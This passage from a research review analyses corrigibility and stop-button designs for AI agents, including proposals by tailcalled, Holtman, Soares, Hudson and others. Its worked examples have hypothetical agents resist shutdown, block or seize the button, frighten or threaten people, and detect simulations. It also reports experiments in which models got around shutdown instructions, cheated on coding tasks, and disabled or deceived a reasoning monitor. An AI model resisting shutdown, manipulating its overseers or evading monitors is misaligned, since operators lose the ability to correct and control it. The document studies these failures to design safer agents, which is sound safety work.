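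Holtman reports that this agent behaves exactly like his earlier one with the balancing term. Changing an agent's values can therefore produce the same behaviour as changing its planning world. He prefers the planning world because a diagram can then show the agent's indifference, whereas showing it with the balancing term requires dense proofs.

The agent is indifferent to the signal from the terminal but not to the terminal itself, so it might take the terminal apart for scrap metal. Holtman suggests placing the terminal far from the paperclip factory and giving the agent scrap and spare parts nearby. With these precautions, designers protect the terminal themselves, whereas B_s automatically protects everything between people's wish and the shutdown.

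Taylor's second problem also appears in the planning world. In simulations that Holtman describes, the people there attack the agent because their terminal doesn't work. He warns that making these people stronger in the model, so that the agent is less willing to fight them, could make the real agent with a terminal more dangerous. A stronger simulated enemy presumably gives it more reason to prepare for an attack. He considers it easier to leave some of people's real weapons out of the agent's model, and he counts the emergency stop button as one of these weapons.

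Planning in a world where the stop button doesn't work can even give the agent a reason to block the button. In another of Holtman's examples, the agent considers threatening to kill people unless they help it make paperclips. The button does nothing in the planning world, but the people there resemble real people and may think it works, so threats are more effective if the agent first blocks their access to it. Suppose threats raise V to 0.90 with the button blocked and 0.85 with it accessible. An agent that uses the planning world blocks the button. Under tailcalled's sum, blocking the button scores at most 0.90 and leaving it accessible scores at least 1.85, so the agent leaves it accessible. It still makes the threats, because they raise V.

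### How tailcalled and Holtman saw the difference

In 2021, Holtman commented that tailcalled's proposal looked very similar to Armstrong's methods or to counterfactual planning, and that he could not follow the description well enough to build the agent in a simple toy world. tailcalled replied by suggesting a gridworld version that swaps the simulated person's reward function.

tailcalled thought the proposals were quite different. In tailcalled's account, Armstrong's counterfactuals concern the AI's values, Holtman's concern the physical world, and tailcalled's own concern human behaviour. tailcalled had only skimmed Holtman's work but expected two advantages from this. The agent would actively help people shut it down, and it would be less likely to get around a restriction by finding the nearest method that the restriction didn't cover.

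The jammed door example supports the first claim, although the help comes from combining the wish with B_s. An agent that maximised V_f alone would leave the door jammed because nobody in its simulation wants to go through it. The second claim holds for methods that work by changing the variable the model sets. If the model sets only attempts to press the button, the agent still has a motive to prevent every other way of stopping it.

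tailcalled also conceded a disadvantage, which is that the proposal relies more on the agent's model being accurate in situations unlike those it has learned from. The model has to predict how people would behave if they wanted to stop an agent that had given them no cause for complaint. Holtman's agent with a terminal only has to keep using its current reward function, which its designers can locate in the program. tailcalled's designers would have to find people's wish inside a learned model of human behaviour. The follow-up, *Information bottleneck for counterfactual corrigibility*, aims to give people richer control than a choice between stopping and continuing, which would require the model to represent many more wishes. Holtman's terminal already offers that kind of control, since people can enter any reward function they are able to write.

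## Beliefs, tests and bets of such an agent

An agent that maximises B_s + V_f acts as if it held a particular false belief, which tailcalled describes in *Stop button* as a fixed 50% uncertainty about whether the agent "should stop" or "should continue". It acts as if people's wish to press the button were evidence about which is true, and as if nothing else in the universe, including the agent itself, could influence that wish.

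One can picture a hidden coin. If it lands heads, people want to stop the agent and its utility is B. If it lands tails, they don't, and its utility is V. For a policy π, such an agent expects

½ · E[B | do(wish = yes), π] + ½ · E[V | do(wish = no), π],

which is half of tailcalled's sum, so policies keep their ranking and open work scores 0.90.

The coin also explains how the agent responds to what it sees. Suppose someone walks towards the button, which happens in 95% of cases after heads and 5% after tails. The agent gives heads a probability of 0.95. Stopping is worth 0.95 and carrying on is worth 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04, so it stops. By contrast, the agent in *stop buttons and causal graphs* is uncertain about the button's position. It ignores a hand moving towards the button and switches off only when it sees the button go down.

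Without any evidence about the coin, the agent could do no better than stop however the coin landed, for an expected utility of 0.50. With clear evidence, its expected utility is 0.90. The agent monitors people so closely because learning how the coin landed is worth the difference, 0.40, and Soares suspected that it would do more than monitor them.

### One coin, two coins, many coins

Soares asked tailcalled to describe what the agent believes and wants, separately from how to produce it. He then tried several descriptions himself and looked for ways to exploit each.

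In the first, a coin flipped at the start of the day decides whether people will want to stop the agent. If events start to depart from the coin's result, some outside force corrects them. Soares observed that the agent would badly want to know how the coin had landed, and tailcalled agreed. Soares also observed that the agent could find out by frightening people. If they try to press the button, the coin probably landed heads. If they don't try when anyone normally would, something is holding them back, so the coin landed tails.

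Suppose that staying ready for both cases until the evening lowers V by 0.05, that an alarm lowers it by 0.02, and that frightened people always try to press the button and succeed unless the outside force stops them. The agent scores 1 + 0.78 = 1.78 on tailcalled's sum if it frightens people in the morning and 1 + 0.75 = 1.75 if it waits, so it frightens them.

tailcalled replied that the coin controls people's wish at every moment, so there is nothing to correct. After heads, people try to press the button at a time unrelated to anything the agent does. If an attempt follows an alarm, the agent regards this as a coincidence. The alarm then gives it no information, and it still has to stay ready for both cases, so frightening people scores only 1.73.

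tailcalled also corrected the post. A simulated run should sometimes begin with people who have no wish to stop the agent and switch partway through to people who do, so that the agent can't tell immediately which case it is in. Soares took this to mean that there were two coins. The first controls people's wish to begin with, the second takes over at some unknown time, and only the second determines the agent's utility. For illustration he gave the second coin a half-life of one year, meaning that the chance that it has yet to land halves every year.

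This agent has a reason to resist shutdown. Suppose people try to stop it on the third day. There is only about a 0.6% chance that the second coin has landed by then, so their wish almost certainly comes from the first coin, which doesn't matter to the agent. The probability that the second coin has landed heads or will do so is 0.503. If the agent lets people stop it, its expected utility is 0.503. If it fends them off until it is sure of the second coin, it can still shut down after heads and get 0.80 after tails, for an expected utility of about 0.90. Even if fending them off lowers its utility by 0.05, the agent does so for the first three years. Soares noted that after twenty years it would be almost certain that the second coin had landed, and would treat people's wish as good evidence of heads.

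Removing the first coin makes matters worse. People then react normally to the agent until the remaining coin lands, after which nothing it does affects whether they want to stop it. Soares expected the agent to keep some people as test subjects, check whether their wishes still responded to its behaviour, and defend itself against shutdown until those wishes stopped responding. In the running example, people want to stop the agent with probability 0.05 after reassurance. With normal reactions, the probability that a test subject would still want to stop it after two separate reassurances is only 0.0025. If that happened, the agent could conclude that the coin had landed heads, and shut down.

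tailcalled then returned to the definitions based on whether people ever try to stop the agent, and Soares again put them in terms of coins. After tails on the first coin, people never want to press the button. After heads, an unknown number of further coins land at unknown times, and the latest one controls whether people want to press it. The agent's utility is V after tails on the first coin and B after heads.

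An attempt to press the button now proves that the first coin landed heads, so the agent gains nothing by holding off shutdown, but it still gains by finding out early how the coin landed. tailcalled expected it simply to watch people carefully, whereas Soares predicted that it would pick up a human and scare them. Soares took tailcalled's remark about the no-op to mean that heads only allows people to want to stop the agent, and that whether they do depends on their ordinary reasons. Scaring them gives them such a reason, so the agent learns as quickly as possible whether the coin allows it.

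Suppose that if the coin lands heads, people react as usual, trying to stop the agent with probability 0.2 after a day of open work and 0.9 after the agent alarms them, while tails prevents any attempt. If a day of open work passes without an attempt, the probability of heads drops from 0.50 to 0.44. If the agent alarms people and they make no attempt, it drops to 0.09. The agent would need more than ten days of open work without an attempt to become equally sure of tails.

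tailcalled objected that frightened people might hide their wish until they could act without fear of revenge. Making the button easy to reach would work better, because people who want to press it and can press it will do so. But tailcalled conceded that some manipulation might help. For instance, the agent could pretend that the button was about to become inaccessible, so that anyone who wanted to press it would hurry, although this trick would work only once. The objection shows that terror is a poor test, but an agent that gains from any test will look for a better one.

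### A wish that runs its own course

Soares then suggested a version that he could not break in thirty seconds, and he counted this as progress. Let D(t) be the strength of people's wish to stop the agent at time t. The agent is certain that the whole course of D, from beginning to end, is independent of its behaviour. Its utility is

U = B if D(t) ever exceeds a fixed threshold,

U = V if it never does.

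This removes the agent's reasons for both kinds of misbehaviour. It gains nothing by frightening people, because it believes that fear cannot make D cross the threshold or cross it sooner. It also gains nothing by holding off shutdown, because nothing can switch its utility back to V once D has crossed the threshold. It still has reason to find out whether D has crossed, so it watches people closely. Soares concluded more generally from this version that an agent that assumes it cannot affect people's wish to stop it has no reason to deceive them about whether its purposes conflict with theirs. He added that he would not be at all shocked if someone found a clever way around it within five minutes.

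If P is the probability that D ever crosses the threshold, a policy π scores

P · E[B | D crosses, π] + (1 − P) · E[V | D never crosses, π].

The agent treats P as a constant, and P = ½ gives half of tailcalled's sum again.

tailcalled doubted that this would work. Soares had introduced the idea as an endless series of coins that together determine how people's wish develops. With endlessly many coins, people will almost certainly want to press the button at some point. The agent would then be sure from the start that its utility was B, and would simply press the button itself.

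Suppose one attempt in a hundred fails when people press the button themselves. Open work then scores 0.99P + 0.80(1 − P), and pressing the button scores P, so the agent prefers to press it when P exceeds about 0.988. If each coin gives people the wish with probability one half, seven coins are enough, since P is then 1 − 1/128, or about 0.992.

The doubt applies to the endless coins, but Soares's definition doesn't require them. Designers could keep P at ½ by giving half of the probability to courses in which D never crosses the threshold, however long the agent runs. This assumption is less realistic, because over a long enough period real people will probably want to stop the agent at some point.

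A commenter asked why the agent wouldn't disable the button, watch whether people tried to press it, and then pursue B in some extreme way. tailcalled answered that B requires the agent to shut down, so it can't pursue B and keep running. The agent could still take control of the button and press it whenever people wanted it to. If this uses as many resources as the lock, the plan scores 1 + 0.75 = 1.75, less than the 1.80 for open work. But if accidental presses reduce open work to 1.72, as in the earlier example with a 10% chance of something falling on the button, the agent prefers to control the button. People could then stop the agent only if it correctly recognised that they wanted the button pressed, and pressed it.

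After talking to someone at MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Soares concluded that tailcalled's idea was essentially equivalent to a simpler one already known there. In the simpler version, a single hidden variable outside physics determines whether the agent should shut down, and the agent assumes it cannot affect this variable.

Once someone has pressed the button, MIRI's agent acts as though the hidden variable is set to "stop", but it doesn't treat the press as evidence about that variable. By its own reckoning, it therefore loses nothing if the button breaks. tailcalled's agent does treat a press as evidence, and since that evidence can be worth up to 0.40, it has a reason to keep the button working. But it has to believe that its own actions can't influence whether people press the button, and Soares considered this set of beliefs more false and more brittle. He thought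 the proposal had the core of a good idea but a lot of unnecessary detail, and it didn't make him much more hopeful about finding a satisfying solution.

### When people visibly react

Real people react to what an agent does, and a capable agent may notice this. In *Information bottleneck for counterfactual corrigibility*, tailcalled credits Soares with the argument and illustrates the danger with an agent that plans the food for a meetup. The agent assumes that each guest's remarks about food express a fixed inner preference, which it wants to discover and satisfy. But the guests keep objecting to a dish on ethical grounds just after the agent suggests it.

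Suppose an objection would follow a suggestion this closely with probability 0.1 if the guests spoke at random times, and with probability 0.9 if they were reacting to the agent. Each such objection multiplies the odds that the guests are reacting by nine. Even if the agent starts with odds of one to a million, seven objections raise them to almost five to one. It then concludes that its own suggestions cause the objections and that the objections are not evidence of the inner preference. Since it followed people's remarks only as evidence of that preference, it no longer has a reason to follow them.

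The same reasoning could undermine a stop button. Soares imagined an agent that notices people's wishes respond to its behaviour and concludes that no coin controls them. Its utility depends on a variable that doesn't seem to exist, so it might prevent people from shutting it down until the variable appeared.

tailcalled thinks that a stop button may escape this problem because it needs only one bit of information. The agent shuts down at the first indication that someone wants to stop it, even if that person then changes their mind. With the same numbers as at the meetup, a single reaction raises the odds from one in a million to about one in 111,000, and then the agent is off. This helps only if the attempt is the first reaction that the agent sees. People may complain, argue and hold meetings for weeks before anyone goes near the button, and each of these reactions is further evidence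 that they respond to the agent.

An agent that is completely certain of its assumption, as in Soares's version, never revises it, however many reactions it sees. If training could produce that certainty, the agent would keep obeying the button but also keep making bad predictions about when people will press it.

### Bets on shutdown

Taylor and Soares each pointed out that an agent like this will lose bets. A nearby agent with ordinary beliefs can offer Taylor's agent bets that make sense only if the press is unrelated to whether anyone pushes the button, and Taylor's agent will accept them. Soares remarked that one could win money from tailcalled's agent by betting on whether people will want to shut it down as soon as it acts frightening.

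For example, suppose a bet gains the agent 0.01 if nobody tries to stop the agent and loses 0.30 if someone does. The loss falls on the agent's operators, so it still matters after a shutdown. V_f describes a world in which nobody tries to stop the agent, so the bet appears in V_f as a sure gain of 0.01. The loss is also missing from B_s, which measures only whether the agent shuts down.

| What the agent does | Chance that someone tries | Change in V_f | Expected change in reality |
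|---|---|---|---|
| Reassures people | 0.05 | +0.01 | −0.0055 |
| Works openly | 0.20 | +0.01 | −0.052 |
| Alarms people | 0.90 | +0.01 | −0.269 |

With a 0.9 chance of an attempt, the bet's real expected value is 0.1 × 0.01 − 0.9 × 0.30 = −0.269. The bet is worth taking only if that chance is below about 3%, but the agent takes it every time. It would still take the bet if the possible loss were 300 instead of 0.30.

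Bets can also change what the agent does. tailcalled imagined someone offering the agent a $100,000 bet on whether people would shut it down for doing something very unsafe. The agent would consider a shutdown unlikely and do the unsafe thing for the money. In the running example, suppose a stranger promises to add 0.03 to V if the agent alarms people and nobody tries to stop it. Alarming people then scores 1 + 0.81 = 1.81, which is more than the 1.80 for open work. People will try to stop the agent nine times out of ten, so the promise adds only 0.003 to V on average.

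The agent can make the same mistake when nobody is betting against it. Suppose that regularly saving its work lowers V by 0.01, and that a shutdown without a saved copy destroys work worth 0.30. If the chance of a shutdown is one in five, saving prevents an average loss of 0.06, so it is worthwhile. But V_f includes only the 0.01 reduction, so the agent never saves its work.

An agent that treats the press as having probability one half makes different mistakes. *Stop buttons and causal graphs* later marked its own design as obsolete because the agent will not make correct side bets on whether someone will press the button. That agent maximises V whether or not the button is down, so it values the first bet at ½ × 0.01 − ½ × 0.30 = −0.145 and refuses it. But it would pay 0.10 for a ticket that returns 0.25 if someone presses the button, since it expects to gain 0.025. If the true chance of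 a press is 1%, it loses 0.0975 on average.

### The price of ignoring the odds

Having the agent use the real probabilities when it bets could remedy this, but it would also make the agent care whether people try to stop it as soon as it has something at stake. Suppose the agent already holds the bet and adds the bet's real expected value to B_s + V_f. Open work then scores 1.80 − 0.052 = 1.748 and reassurance scores 1.78 − 0.0055 = 1.7745, so the agent reassures people to protect its stake. An agent that refused every bet could still have a similar stake, such as unsaved work or a contract with a penalty for stopping early.

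*An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* argues that this conflict is unavoidable. It claims to prove that an agent that should be indifferent to an event, such as its own shutdown, cannot robustly and coherently satisfy two conditions at once. The first, "sane pure bets", constrains the agent's preferences between actions that make the event equally likely. This condition applies to the bet in the example as long as taking or refusing it doesn't affect whether people try to stop the agent. The second, "weak indifference", seems necessary for robust indifference to the event, but not sufficient.

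Corrigibility may therefore require some inefficiency. An agent that mostly works in a factory and rarely meets anyone who wants to bet on its shutdown might lose little. The problem is more serious if strangers can pay the agent to behave dangerously, because then the losses aren't only financial.

Designers can avoid some of the losses by including them in B. If B falls by 0.30 when a shutdown leads to that loss, the first bet changes the agent's total by 0.01 − 0.30 = −0.29, so the agent refuses it and also starts saving its work. Since the model still fixes people's wish in both terms, the agent gains no motive to manipulate them. But it now weighs a shutdown and an uninterrupted run equally, whatever their real probabilities. Even if people try to stop it only 1% of the time, so that the bet gains 0.0069 on average, the agent refuses it, though refusing a few good bets does seem safer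 than accepting ruinous ones. Other fixed weights would suit other situations, but none can match a probability that changes with the agent's behaviour.

Soares remained uncomfortable with an agent that believes something false, or acts as if it did. He thought that if a scheme depends on the agent never realising a true fact, its designers should notice this and state it clearly at the start. tailcalled agreed that an arbitrary falsehood would be deeply concerning, but argued that this one follows from a chosen objective, B_s + V_f, and that the system optimising it doesn't have to believe the falsehood. One can therefore work out the consequences from the objective and the real world, without asking what a deluded agent would do.

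This answers part of the objection. An agent that calculates both terms itself can have entirely accurate beliefs. It can predict a 0.9 probability that people will try to stop it after an alarm, and that its operators will lose an average of 0.269 on the bet. Designers who can read its model can find these forecasts there. But the agent still takes the bet, because the forecasts don't affect its score. tailcalled suggested that the proposal might need to be combined with something else, such as an agent made up of subagents.

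## Training an agent on counterfactual human behaviour

In *Stop button*, tailcalled sketches how designers might train an agent to maximise B_s + V_f using deep learning, which adjusts a neural network's parameters in many small steps. The policy is trained only in simulations generated by a learned model of the world.

### Simulated runs and updates

The procedure has five steps:

1. The designers train separate models of physical events and of people. The first supplies what people see and hear, and the second returns how their bodies move.
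2. They sample a situation and simulate it under the agent's current policy.
3. They simulate it once with a model of people in which someone wants to press the button, and once with a model in which nobody ever does. Call these a stop run and a quiet run.
4. After the stop run they shift the policy's parameters slightly in the direction that raises B. After the quiet run they shift them in the direction that raises V.
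5. They repeat this for many situations.

In some stop runs, people start wanting to stop the agent only partway through. Simulating long stretches of time would take too much computation, so tailcalled would often cut a run short and have the agent estimate the remaining utility. tailcalled was not sure how to build a world model whose human part can be replaced.

In the running example, suppose the policy works openly but has a small probability of doing something else first. The table gives the change in average score per unit of that probability, which shows the direction of the updates. The last column is for ordinary training on V, with simulated people who react to the agent.

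| Other first action | B in stop runs | V in quiet runs | V when people react |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reassure people | 0 | −0.02 | +0.101 |
| Alarm people | 0 | −0.02 | −0.562 |
| Lock the button away | −1 | −0.05 | +0.110 |
| Press the button itself | 0 | −0.80 | −0.640 |

Ordinary training makes reassurance and the lock more likely. tailcalled's training makes all four alternatives less likely, and it works hardest against the lock.

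### The locked lair

Soares's Tuesday agent locked people out because their wish to stop it had ordinary causes. tailcalled answered with a similar agent that builds a ray for turning everything into paperclips and, perhaps because of its random starting parameters, also an impenetrable lair. In stop runs nobody can get in to stop it, so B is 0 and the updates work against the locked lair. Three policies would avoid the loss:

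- never build or lock the lair;
- leave it unlocked if people want to stop the agent;
- lock it unless the agent detects that it is in a simulation where the designers have set people's wish.

tailcalled would accept either of the first two, preferably the one with no lair. The policy that detects simulations is the dangerous one, and it has to rely on what the agent can observe. A wish that appears for no reason suggests a simulation, while a wish that follows the unveiling of a paperclip ray suggests the real world. But the stop runs use the agent's own policy, so they include whatever it does to provoke people. If the ray is already visible in half of them when the wish sets in, an agent that locks the lair whenever people have a visible reason gets a B of only 0.5.

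This prevents an agent from using simple tests to detect a simulation. It is less effective against an agent that examines a long record of how people respond to it, because few simulated runs contain a record like the real one.

### Would the agent learn that it can influence people?

tailcalled argued that training gives the agent no reason to manipulate anyone. For training to favour frightening people, some run would have to score higher because the agent frightened them into wanting a shutdown, and no run does. The agent wouldn't even learn that it has this influence, because the simulated people's wish never depends on what it does.

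Soares doubted that a capable system's plans would follow the training signal so closely. Evolution rewarded humans for general problem-solving and enjoying sex, among other things, and people later combined these traits to invent condoms, which evolution had never rewarded. Similarly, training an agent to make paperclips well would reward a general habit of working out what is going on. The agent could then apply that habit to its operators, even though no update had rewarded it for doing so.

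tailcalled replied that the network could learn an exception. It might predict from everything else it knows that threats make people want to stop an AI, and then learn a connection that cancels this prediction in the one case where the training data contradict it. Neural networks have plenty of room for such connections, and most people seem untroubled by odd exceptions to what they believe. Soares thought a highly intelligent agent would react more like "WTF?!". Physical cause and effect would explain all its other observations, so it would conclude, correctly, that some outside force was acting on people's brains.

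During training, an outside force keeps people's wishes independent of the agent's actions. An agent that has learned this independence as a bare exception behaves just like one that has worked out the reason for it. In deployment, people's wishes do respond to the agent. The first agent may go on treating them as independent of its actions, but the second notices that the outside force has gone. Soares expected the second agent either to hold off shutdown until the force returned or to pursue whatever fragments of its training still seemed to apply.

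Evidence about how trained models generalise doesn't clearly favour either side. Thorstad discusses a 2023 result by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, who assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that fits its training. In some new situations, most of those functions favour avoiding shutdown. Thorstad rejects the assumption because current models learn general features and apply them to new cases. For example, a model that wouldn't steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino one. If "let people stop you" is such a feature, this favours tailcalled's side. But "people react to threats" is also a general feature, and nearly everything else the agent learns about people would support it.

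Thorstad also reviews an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that requesting the next one would shut them down. OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 got around the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to comply reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three models by explaining how to carry out the shutdown. The models evidently kept their habit of finishing tasks when the original instructions didn't say whether finishing or shutting down took priority, and they mostly kept their habit of following clear instructions. None of them had trained on people whose wishes were fixed, so we can't tell from the experiment whether an agent would learn tailcalled's exception.

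Both sides made concessions. tailcalled had suggested that a real situation counts as familiar if it has a reasonable probability in training, but later withdrew this, giving a counterexample. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of thirty flips is thirty heads. Someone who estimates the coin's bias from the flips will usually do well, but after thirty heads they will conclude that tails is impossible. A method that nearly always works can therefore fail on the most probable sequence. tailcalled also admitted underestimating the objection, and granted that an agent that kept running might gather enough evidence to overwhelm its training.

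Soares called generalisation a broader alignment problem that he was happy to set aside when considering only shutdown. He counted the final version of the agent's beliefs as progress, though he did not know how to train an agent to hold them. He thought that tailcalled's training would not produce those beliefs, and he would not accept a solution that relies on the training data containing no direct incentive to manipulate.

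### The number of possible wishes

tailcalled came to see the objection as a strong one for any AI that people want to keep steering. An agent that shuts down at the first attempt has few cases to learn. If people have ten chances to press the button, the first attempt comes at one of the ten or never comes, which makes eleven cases. Now suppose that on each of ten occasions people can ask a meal planner for any of five dishes. There are 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, possible sequences of requests, and each further occasion multiplies the number by five. Most of these sequences look nothing like the behaviour of real people, who respond to what the planner has just suggested. Realistic sequences therefore count for almost nothing in the agent's average score.

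In tailcalled's version of this training, each run begins with a randomly chosen dish. The simulated guests bring it up unprompted and give random reasons for wanting it, and the agent scores if they get it. Real guests might object right after each suggestion, and in the earlier example seven such objections were enough for the agent to conclude that it was causing them.

Simulated guests sometimes seem to react in this way by coincidence, and an agent that then ignores them loses points. But if each coincidence has a probability of 0.1, seven in a row occur once in ten million runs. If a run is worth at most 1 point, ignoring guests after seven objections lowers the agent's average score by at most 0.0000001, so training hardly discourages it. tailcalled concluded that, in general, real events should not look like astronomical coincidences by the standards of training.

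One possible repair makes the simulated people more realistic. The designers first simulate how people would respond to the current policy, then change that behaviour just enough that the people do or don't try to stop the agent. This gives the agent influence over the simulated people again, and so a reason to manipulate them. tailcalled considered making the training updates ignore that influence. If U(π′, π) is the score of policy π′ when the simulated people's behaviour comes from their response to π, training looks for a policy π such that no π′ makes U(π′, π) higher than U(π, π). This resembles Taylor and Olah's acceptable plans.

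Such updates may never settle, as in the earlier example where people press the button exactly when the agent expands. tailcalled therefore suggested maximising

U(π, π) − max U(π′, π),

where the maximum is over π′. The difference is never positive, and it is 0 exactly when no alternative beats π. tailcalled was unsure about this version too, because it changes the problem and relies on the subtraction to cancel the agent's influence over people.

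### Conditional and counterfactual terms together

Another repair, which tailcalled called conditional+counterfactual corrigibility, uses ordinary conditioning to keep the simulated situations realistic. Let S be the condition that people do want to press the button and F the condition that they don't. For either condition C, define

Control(C) = E[B_s | C] + E[V_f | C],

and let the agent maximise U = Control(S) + Control(F). Conditioning on S selects histories in which people have ordinary reasons for wanting the agent stopped. Within those histories the agent considers what would happen if they kept the wish and what would happen if they lost it. By the no-op rule,

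U = E[B | S] + E[V_f | S] + E[B_s | F] + E[V | F].

Two of the four terms now describe what actually happens. This helps in the earlier example where people want to stop the agent only after a flood that also ruins the button's wiring. The original sum made waterproofing worth at most 0.01 of V, because floods are rare. In the new sum, waterproofing raises E[B | S] from 0 to 1. Since V counts twice, the agent would give up as much as 0.5 of V for it.

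Conditioning on whether people want to stop the agent also brings back the problem of managing the news. In the earlier example, V is 1.0 with good luck and 0.6 with bad luck, and people want to stop the agent one time in five regardless of its luck. Suppose the agent can give up 0.02 of V to arrange to frighten people whenever its luck is bad, so that they always want to stop it then. Both B terms stay at 1.

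| | V_f given S | V given F | Sum of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work openly | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.600 |
| Frighten people after bad luck | 0.647 | 0.98 | 1.627 |

The agent frightens people, because moving the unlucky cases out of F raises the average over F by more than it lowers the other average. People then want to stop it 60% of the time instead of 20%. Under the original B_s + V_f, frightening them would lower the agent's utility by 0.02.

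tailcalled suspected that the conditions might reintroduce such motives but couldn't immediately construct a case. The case tailcalled did examine is an agent that seizes its button and openly mass-produces paperclips. Given S, this quickly shows the agent whether people will try to stop it. Given F, people see the paperclips and still don't want to stop it, which would take something like a black hole swallowing the Earth. V would be very low in that world, so the agent refrains. tailcalled did not think this was sane reasoning to rely on and wanted a more principled fix.

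### Hudson's predictions of refusal

No published experiment appears to train an agent on B_s + V_f or on either of its repairs. The closest tests use a different counterfactual. In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2025) scores an agent by the reward it would get if it refused to be shut down or changed, even when it accepts.

In Hudson's design each action includes a decision about whether to accept any update, such as a shutdown or a new goal, that people request through an approved channel. Refusing costs nothing. The agent's reward for action a is

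R = Q(a, refuse) + δ if it accepts, and R = Q(a, refuse) if it does not,

where Q(a, refuse) is the total future reward it predicts under its original goal if it takes a and refuses, and δ is a small bonus. The agent receives this reward as soon as it has chosen and maximises only that immediate reward. Its long-term aims enter through the prediction.

With δ = 0.1 in the running example, working openly and accepting shutdown scores 0.90. Locking the button away and accepting scores 0.85, and working openly but refusing scores 0.80. The agent gains nothing by avoiding a request, because its score is already calculated as if it could have refused. Hudson proves that the agent performs as well as one with the original goal until someone requests an update, provided that preserving the goal isn't part of the goal itself and that an action's effects don't depend on the goal behind it. If blocking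 requests took no effort, it would score the same as working openly, so Hudson advises making the channel take at least a little effort to disrupt.

Hudson first tested this in a gridworld where the agent has to cross two tiles to reach a goal worth 32 points. Each tile triggers a shutdown request 90% of the time unless the agent has pushed a button that disables that tile. Only one tile is an approved channel, and the agent can refuse requests from that tile. Hudson trained 64 agents of each kind, first on demonstrations of refusal and then on 1,024 episodes of their own. The results with both tiles active were as follows.

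| Agent | Accepted approved shutdown | Disabled approved tile | Reached goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hudson's transformation | 89% | 3% | 11% |
| Ordinary reward | 6% | 11% | 88% |
| Extra 2 points for shutdown | 6% | 11% | 86% |
| Extra 128 points for shutdown | 9% | 11% | 86% |
| Unable to refuse | 0% | 63% | 48% |

Since the tile makes a request only 90% of the time, 89% is close to perfect. The agents that couldn't refuse learned to prevent the request instead. But the agents that could earn 128 points for shutting down should also have accepted the request, since the goal was worth only 32. Their failure suggests that they hadn't trained long enough to unlearn the demonstrations, which makes Hudson's method look better by comparison.

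In the other gridworld, agents trained for 16,384 episodes, collecting ripe and unripe fruit. Picking unripe fruit under supervision usually triggered an update to a policy that picks only ripe fruit. Where fruit was plentiful, agents with Hudson's reward accepted 98% of these updates and agents with a large bonus for updating accepted 96%. Where fruit was scarce, the figures were 95% and 74%. Agents with the ordinary reward accepted about 5%. Agents that couldn't refuse updates avoided supervised fruit, picking 0.33 pieces on average where fruit was plentiful, compared with 7.82 for agents with the ordinary reward.

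In the paper's August 2026 revision, Hudson also reports a test on the language models Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo. The models received 64 coding tasks they could pass only by cheating, and a monitor that read their reasoning would shut them down if it detected cheating. When they could disable the monitor, they did so in 73% of cases on average. A prompt describing Hudson's goal lowered this to 1%, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17% to 0.1%. However, the prompt told them to act as though they would disable the monitor "but without actually disabling" it. The test therefore shows that the models can follow such an instruction, but it is weak evidence of what they would do after training on Hudson's reward.

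Hudson's design answers part of Soares's objection. The agent can learn the effects of refusing by sometimes refusing, and nobody has to train it on people whose wishes don't depend on its behaviour. But this works only if refusing is as harmless in reality as in the gridworlds, where nobody reacts to it. If people respond to a refusal by trying to stop the agent in other ways, as in Taylor's example, the agent again has a reason to reassure them. Hudson's reward also gives the agent no reason to repair a broken button, since the prediction in that reward assumes that the agent refuses every request.

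### Training without a counterfactual term

In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025) train agents, without a counterfactual term, to have no preference about how long they run while still working well within whatever time they have. The agents collect coins in a gridworld with a button that delays shutdown. Within each group of 64 runs, every earlier run of the same length multiplies the reward by 0.9, so the best policy chooses between short and long runs at random. After 131,072 runs, ten of these agents scored 0.99 for randomness on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.20 for ten conventional agents. These agents collected 90% of the coins available in the time they had chosen, and the conventional agents collected 94%. The researchers argue that an agent with no preference about run length also won't sacrifice anything to avoid shutdown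 in uncertain situations, but they call this argument somewhat speculative and have yet to test it.

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extend the method to neural-network agents and language models. According to the paper's October 2026 update, some of the earlier language-model results were partly due to the order of the answer options, so the researchers repeated those experiments with larger models and randomised the order. They report that their gridworld agents were 11% or 17% more useful than conventional agents on a test set, depending on the training algorithm. This measure, too, compares an agent's results only with what it could have achieved in the same time. Thorstad objects that it leaves out the main drawback, which is that if delaying shutdown made a thousand more coins available, the agent would still pass them up half the time.

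## Two subagents with opposite assumptions about the button

*A Shutdown Problem Proposal* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) scores an agent on the same two counterfactual terms as Taylor's die, but doesn't add them. It divides the agent into two subagents, each of which maximises its own expected utility. One subagent assumes that the button will stay up, and the other assumes that it will go down. The agent takes an action only if both subagents accept it.

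The toy problem is almost the same as that of Soares and colleagues, with one action before people decide whether to press the button and one after. The subagents choose what they want as follows:

- The first subagent maximises E[V | do(unpressed), observations].
- The second subagent maximises E[B | do(pressed), observations].

Each subagent treats the button's state as having no cause in the world. B may be any utility function that rewards shutting down. If either subagent vetoes an action, the agent takes a default action that the designers chose in advance. The subagents can negotiate and sign binding contracts, and Wentworth and Lorell assume that the default is not the best possible outcome for either subagent.

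Everitt, commenting as tom4everitt, thought the design closely related to Taylor's method, which he and Carey had formalised as causal indifference.

### Why vetoes need the opposite assumptions

Vetoes alone would not keep an agent away from its button. *Why Not Subagents?*, an earlier post by Wentworth and Lorell, gives an example in which John and David share a pizza and swap it for another only if both prefer the new one. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. They can do better with a contract in which John sometimes allows the first swap and David sometimes allows the second. With the right probabilities, they end up with anchovy as often as before, and sometimes get pepperoni when they would have had mushroom.

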